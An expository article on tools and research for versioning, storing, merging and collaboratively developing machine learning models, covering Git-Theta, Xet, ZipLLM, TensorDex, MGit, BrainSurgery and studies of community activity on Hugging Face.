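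Work on the tool itself has almost stopped. In the year before July 2025, nobody opened an issue (a bug report or request) and there was only one pull request, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / r-three / git-theta issue stats*. By then, three people had opened all 81 of the project's issues, and seven had opened its 60 pull requests. About 87% of all the pull requests came from collaborators, people with direct access granted by the project's owners. Fifteen issues had the label "good first issue", a common way to invite newcomers, but few newcomers seem to have responded.

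As of November 2025, the latest version of Git-Theta was 0.2.0, which added support for safetensors, a widely used checkpoint format. It probably dates from around May 2023, because the newest release was a year old in May 2024 and somebody had used Git-Theta with safetensors by then. In November 2025, Kandpal and colleagues' user guide still described the project as under active development.

The only person outside the project known to have published a model built with Git-Theta was a Hugging Face employee with the username julien-c. In spring 2024, julien-c made two test repositories and grouped them under the heading "Playing with git-theta". In one, *git-theta-small-pytorch*, julien-c committed a PyTorch checkpoint and then applied a LoRA update to it. The other tracks a safetensors checkpoint.

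These counts are a rough measure of use. A company could track its private models with Git-Theta for years after a single download, while automated tests can download the same package many times a day. People can also use Git-Theta to contribute to models without contributing to the tool itself, just as most people who use Git have never sent its developers a patch. But the collaboration Raffel wanted would take place in public, among strangers, so a successful project of that kind should be fairly easy to find.

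### Storing many similar models

Other developers have since worked on parts of the same problem, and storage has become the most urgent part. According to *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models and datasets on the Hugging Face Hub grew from 0.28 petabytes in 2023 to over 76 petabytes (76 million gigabytes) by the end of 2025. Fine-tuned models, many of them only slightly different from their base model, made up 99.1% of model storage.

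Hugging Face has been replacing Git LFS with a system called Xet, which became the default for new users in May 2025. By July, 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes had moved to it, according to Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025). Git-Theta, which stores its data in Git LFS, should still work with the Hub because Hugging Face accepts uploads from older software and moves them to Xet in the background.

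Xet divides every file into chunks of about 64 KB and stores only the chunks that it doesn't already have. According to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, it slides a hash function along each file's bytes and starts a new chunk wherever the result matches a set pattern. If somebody inserts a few bytes near the beginning, the later cuts still fall at the same places in the content, so the later chunks stay identical. If Xet cut at fixed distances instead, every later chunk would change.

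A chunk is a stretch of bytes that, unlike a parameter group, has no role of its own in the model. The 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the earlier example takes up 67 MB in the 32-bit format, or about a thousand chunks. The amount of new data each system must store depends on where the changes fall. The figures below are estimates before compression, and they assume that the contributor tells Git-Theta which type of update she made.

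| Change to the matrix | New data with Xet | New data with Git-Theta |
|---|---|---|
| One row of 4,096 values | About 0.1 MB | About 0.03 MB |
| 0.5% of values, scattered at random | About 67 MB | About 0.7 MB |
| Low-rank update with rank 8, added into the matrix | About 67 MB | About 0.3 MB |
| Every value | 67 MB | 67 MB |

Xet's deduplication doesn't help when changes are scattered, because each chunk holds about 16,000 values. If 0.5% of them change at random, a typical chunk contains about 80 changed values, and the chance that a given chunk is unchanged is practically zero. A contributor could avoid the problem by uploading her LoRA matrices as a separate small file, but then every user has to combine them with the right base model.

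Xet's advantage is that it works on any file and requires nothing from the contributor. It also finds identical chunks across different repositories, while Git-Theta looks for duplicates only within one project. But Xet can't show a maintainer which matrix changed, and it doesn't merge models.

Neither system helps much with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes nearly every number by a little. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, addressed this case with a system called zLLM, also known as ZipLLM. It first stores identical tensors (the storage researchers' word for parameter groups) only once. For the rest, it compares the fine-tuned model with its base model bit by bit, writing 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. For two 8-bit numbers, this might give

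01011010 XOR 01011001 = 00000011.

After light fine-tuning, most of the result is zeros, which compress well. Repeating the operation with the base model restores the fine-tuned model exactly. The system cut storage by 49.5% on 1,742 randomly chosen language models.

This depends on comparing each model with a similar one. Lan and colleagues tested the choice of match on five variants of one Qwen model. Comparing all of them with the original pre-trained model saved 29% of their storage, while choosing the best match for each saved 47%. The best match can also differ between matrices in the same model. TensorDex therefore makes a compact fingerprint of each tensor, uses the fingerprints to predict which pairs will compress well, and stores each tensor as a difference from a close match anywhere in the collection. It cut the storage of 2,890 randomly sampled models by 70.5%, leaving 37% less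 data than ZipLLM did.

TensorDex and ZipLLM therefore save space on dense updates, where Git-Theta saves least. They also make small updates, Raffel's first requirement, less urgent for anyone paying for storage. But a LoRA update is still far smaller than a compressed difference, and neither system makes a fully fine-tuned model easier to review or merge.

### Testing, updating and editing models

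MGit is the system closest to Git-Theta in purpose. Researchers at Microsoft, Columbia and Stanford presented it a few weeks after the Git-Theta paper appeared (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023). *MGit* focuses on what happens to a family of models when one of them changes. The system keeps a lineage graph that links each model to its earlier versions and to the models it came from. Users can attach tests to a model, as well as a creation function, which is code that makes the model from its parents, usually by fine-tuning.

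If a developer fixes a fault in a base model, MGit can follow the links to the models derived from it and rerun their creation functions to produce new versions. In one test, the researchers retrained a language model on deliberately altered text, then used MGit to rebuild its task-specific descendants. Most of the descendants became more accurate on altered text, although their own training data contained none. In a study of 20 practitioners for the later conference version, Hao and colleagues found that participants completed an updating task three times faster on average with MGit.

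Automatic updating would be harder to arrange among strangers. MGit can rebuild a model only if it has the training code and data, and somebody has to pay for the computation. A hospital that fine-tuned a public model on patient records could not share those records, though it could run MGit privately.

MGit also has a more cautious rule for merging than Git-Theta. If two people changed the same layer, it reports a conflict. If they changed different layers but one layer's output feeds into the other, or a later layer uses the outputs of both, it reports a possible conflict and requires tests. Otherwise it merges the changes automatically. Most neural networks pass data through their layers in sequence, so in nearly any pair of layers, one depends on the other. Automatic merges would therefore be rare, except in cases such as changes to separate output layers for different tasks. This is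 inconvenient for maintainers but sensible, because merging can be unreliable.

MGit's storage results confirm that storing identical arrays once isn't enough. In four of the five collections of models that Hao and colleagues tested, this alone saved at most about 5% by the compression ratios they report, though their text gives somewhat higher figures for two of them. It worked well only for models trained to share 98% of their parameters, which shrank almost fivefold. For the others, MGit also compressed the differences between parent and child, rounding each difference Δ to a whole number of small steps:

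q = ⌊Δ / (2 log(1 + ε)) + 0.5⌋.

With the default ε of 10⁻⁴, a step is about 0.0002. MGit stores a difference of 0.00065 as 3 and later restores it as 0.0006. Differences smaller than half a step become 0. This compression made the four collections 2.1 to 7 times smaller. The restored models are not exact copies, so MGit rejects the compression if accuracy on the attached tests falls too far. Hugging Face told Wang and colleagues that it could not accept inexact copies on the Hub.

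Mergekit, a popular tool for merging models, uses written recipes that name the input models and the merging method. Anyone with the same inputs can run a recipe to make the same merged model. BrainSurgery extends this approach to many other edits, such as deleting layers, renaming arrays and changing number formats. *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) describes plans that list the edits in order, along with checks that the result must pass. One example plan has 25 lines, compared with 54 for an equivalent Python program.

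Such a recipe is a short text file, so plain Git can track it, show what changed and merge two people's edits. A maintainer can also read it before accepting it, which she can't do with a matrix of 16 million numbers. Barmina and colleagues tested this kind of review by giving AI coding agents either a correct edit or one with a single planted fault. The agents rejected every faulty BrainSurgery plan but also some correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 94.2%, about the same as the 95.0% they reached with ordinary Python code.

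Recipes work for edits that a few instructions can describe completely. They can't replace the stored parameters of a trained model unless they also include the training data and enough detail to repeat the run. Git-Theta can record the result of training without this information.

None of these projects appears to be based on Git-Theta. Xet began with a paper called *Git is for Data* and a company, XetHub, that Hugging Face later acquired. The 2023 version of the MGit paper doesn't cite Git-Theta, and the ZipLLM, TensorDex and BrainSurgery papers don't mention it in their discussions of related systems.

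### Has model development become collaborative?

There is still no reliable record of which model came from which, despite better storage and merging tools. Lan and colleagues examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% named a base model. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3% did not. Some of the models that don't name a base are original and have none, but the researchers count 99.6% of models on the site as fine-tuned versions. The labels can also be wrong, because people copy descriptions from other repositories.

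Missing lineage makes collaboration harder. A maintainer who doesn't know the common ancestor of two models can't calculate what each contributor changed, and she has less reason to expect that averaging them will work. She also may not know whether she can legally use the result. The maker of OrangeMix, a popular model for drawing anime images, warned that many of the models merged into it relied on a leaked model, and users kept asking whether they could use OrangeMix commercially.

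Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, looked for lasting communities around models on Hugging Face. They collected public discussions and pull requests for 1,122,334 models between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any discussions or pull requests. Activity on a model lasted about 43 days on average and involved about two people.

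The researchers also studied how activity changed over time. Among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments and the number of participants usually peaked soon after release and fell sharply within about 50 days. For models with at least ten contributors, they calculated Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of weeks:

τ = (pairs in which activity rose − pairs in which it fell) / all pairs.

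A steady rise in activity gives a score of 1, and a steady fall gives −1. Models with more than 100 contributors consistently scored below −0.3, which means that, ignoring ties, activity fell in at least 65% of the pairs. Larger communities tended to decline more strongly, whereas popular open-source software projects usually last longer.

People kept taking part, however, and total comments on the site were 769% higher in the last three months of the study than in the first three. Users of MLX, Apple's machine learning software, would gather around a new model, help each other run it, then leave for the next release. Choksi and colleagues call such groups nomadic and compare the pattern to a software project suffering a hostile fork every 50 days, with the community leaving each time for a rival copy.

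They conclude that open models mostly attract users rather than developers, and they doubt that the principles of open-source software carry over. Outside contributions tended to improve the documentation rather than the model. The researchers argue that this is partly because a team with limited computing power often gains more by training a new model than by updating an old one. That is a serious difficulty for Raffel's proposal, because reducing the storage that updates need does not by itself make an old model worth updating.

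The study probably underestimates collaboration, because it covers only activity on Hugging Face. EleutherAI, a research group with many volunteer contributors, does most of its work on the chat service Discord and uses Hugging Face mainly to distribute finished models. Counting discussions also misses people who improve a model by publishing their own fine-tuned version. This is also shared work, but the improvement doesn't reach the original model unless somebody merges it.

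Some models did keep active communities. BLOOM, one of the two community efforts Raffel had cited, and Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, were among those with the most sustained participation. Of the models in the study, Geneformer comes closest to the kind of project Raffel described. One researcher maintains it on behalf of a consortium, and anyone may use it without special restrictions. The maintainer answered every request for data and code that the study describes. Geneformer's pull requests included substantial technical contributions, whereas other models usually received minor edits to documentation.

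Choksi and colleagues do not report whether any of those contributions changed Geneformer's parameters. A Hugging Face repository can also contain code for preparing data and running a model, which outsiders can improve with ordinary Git.
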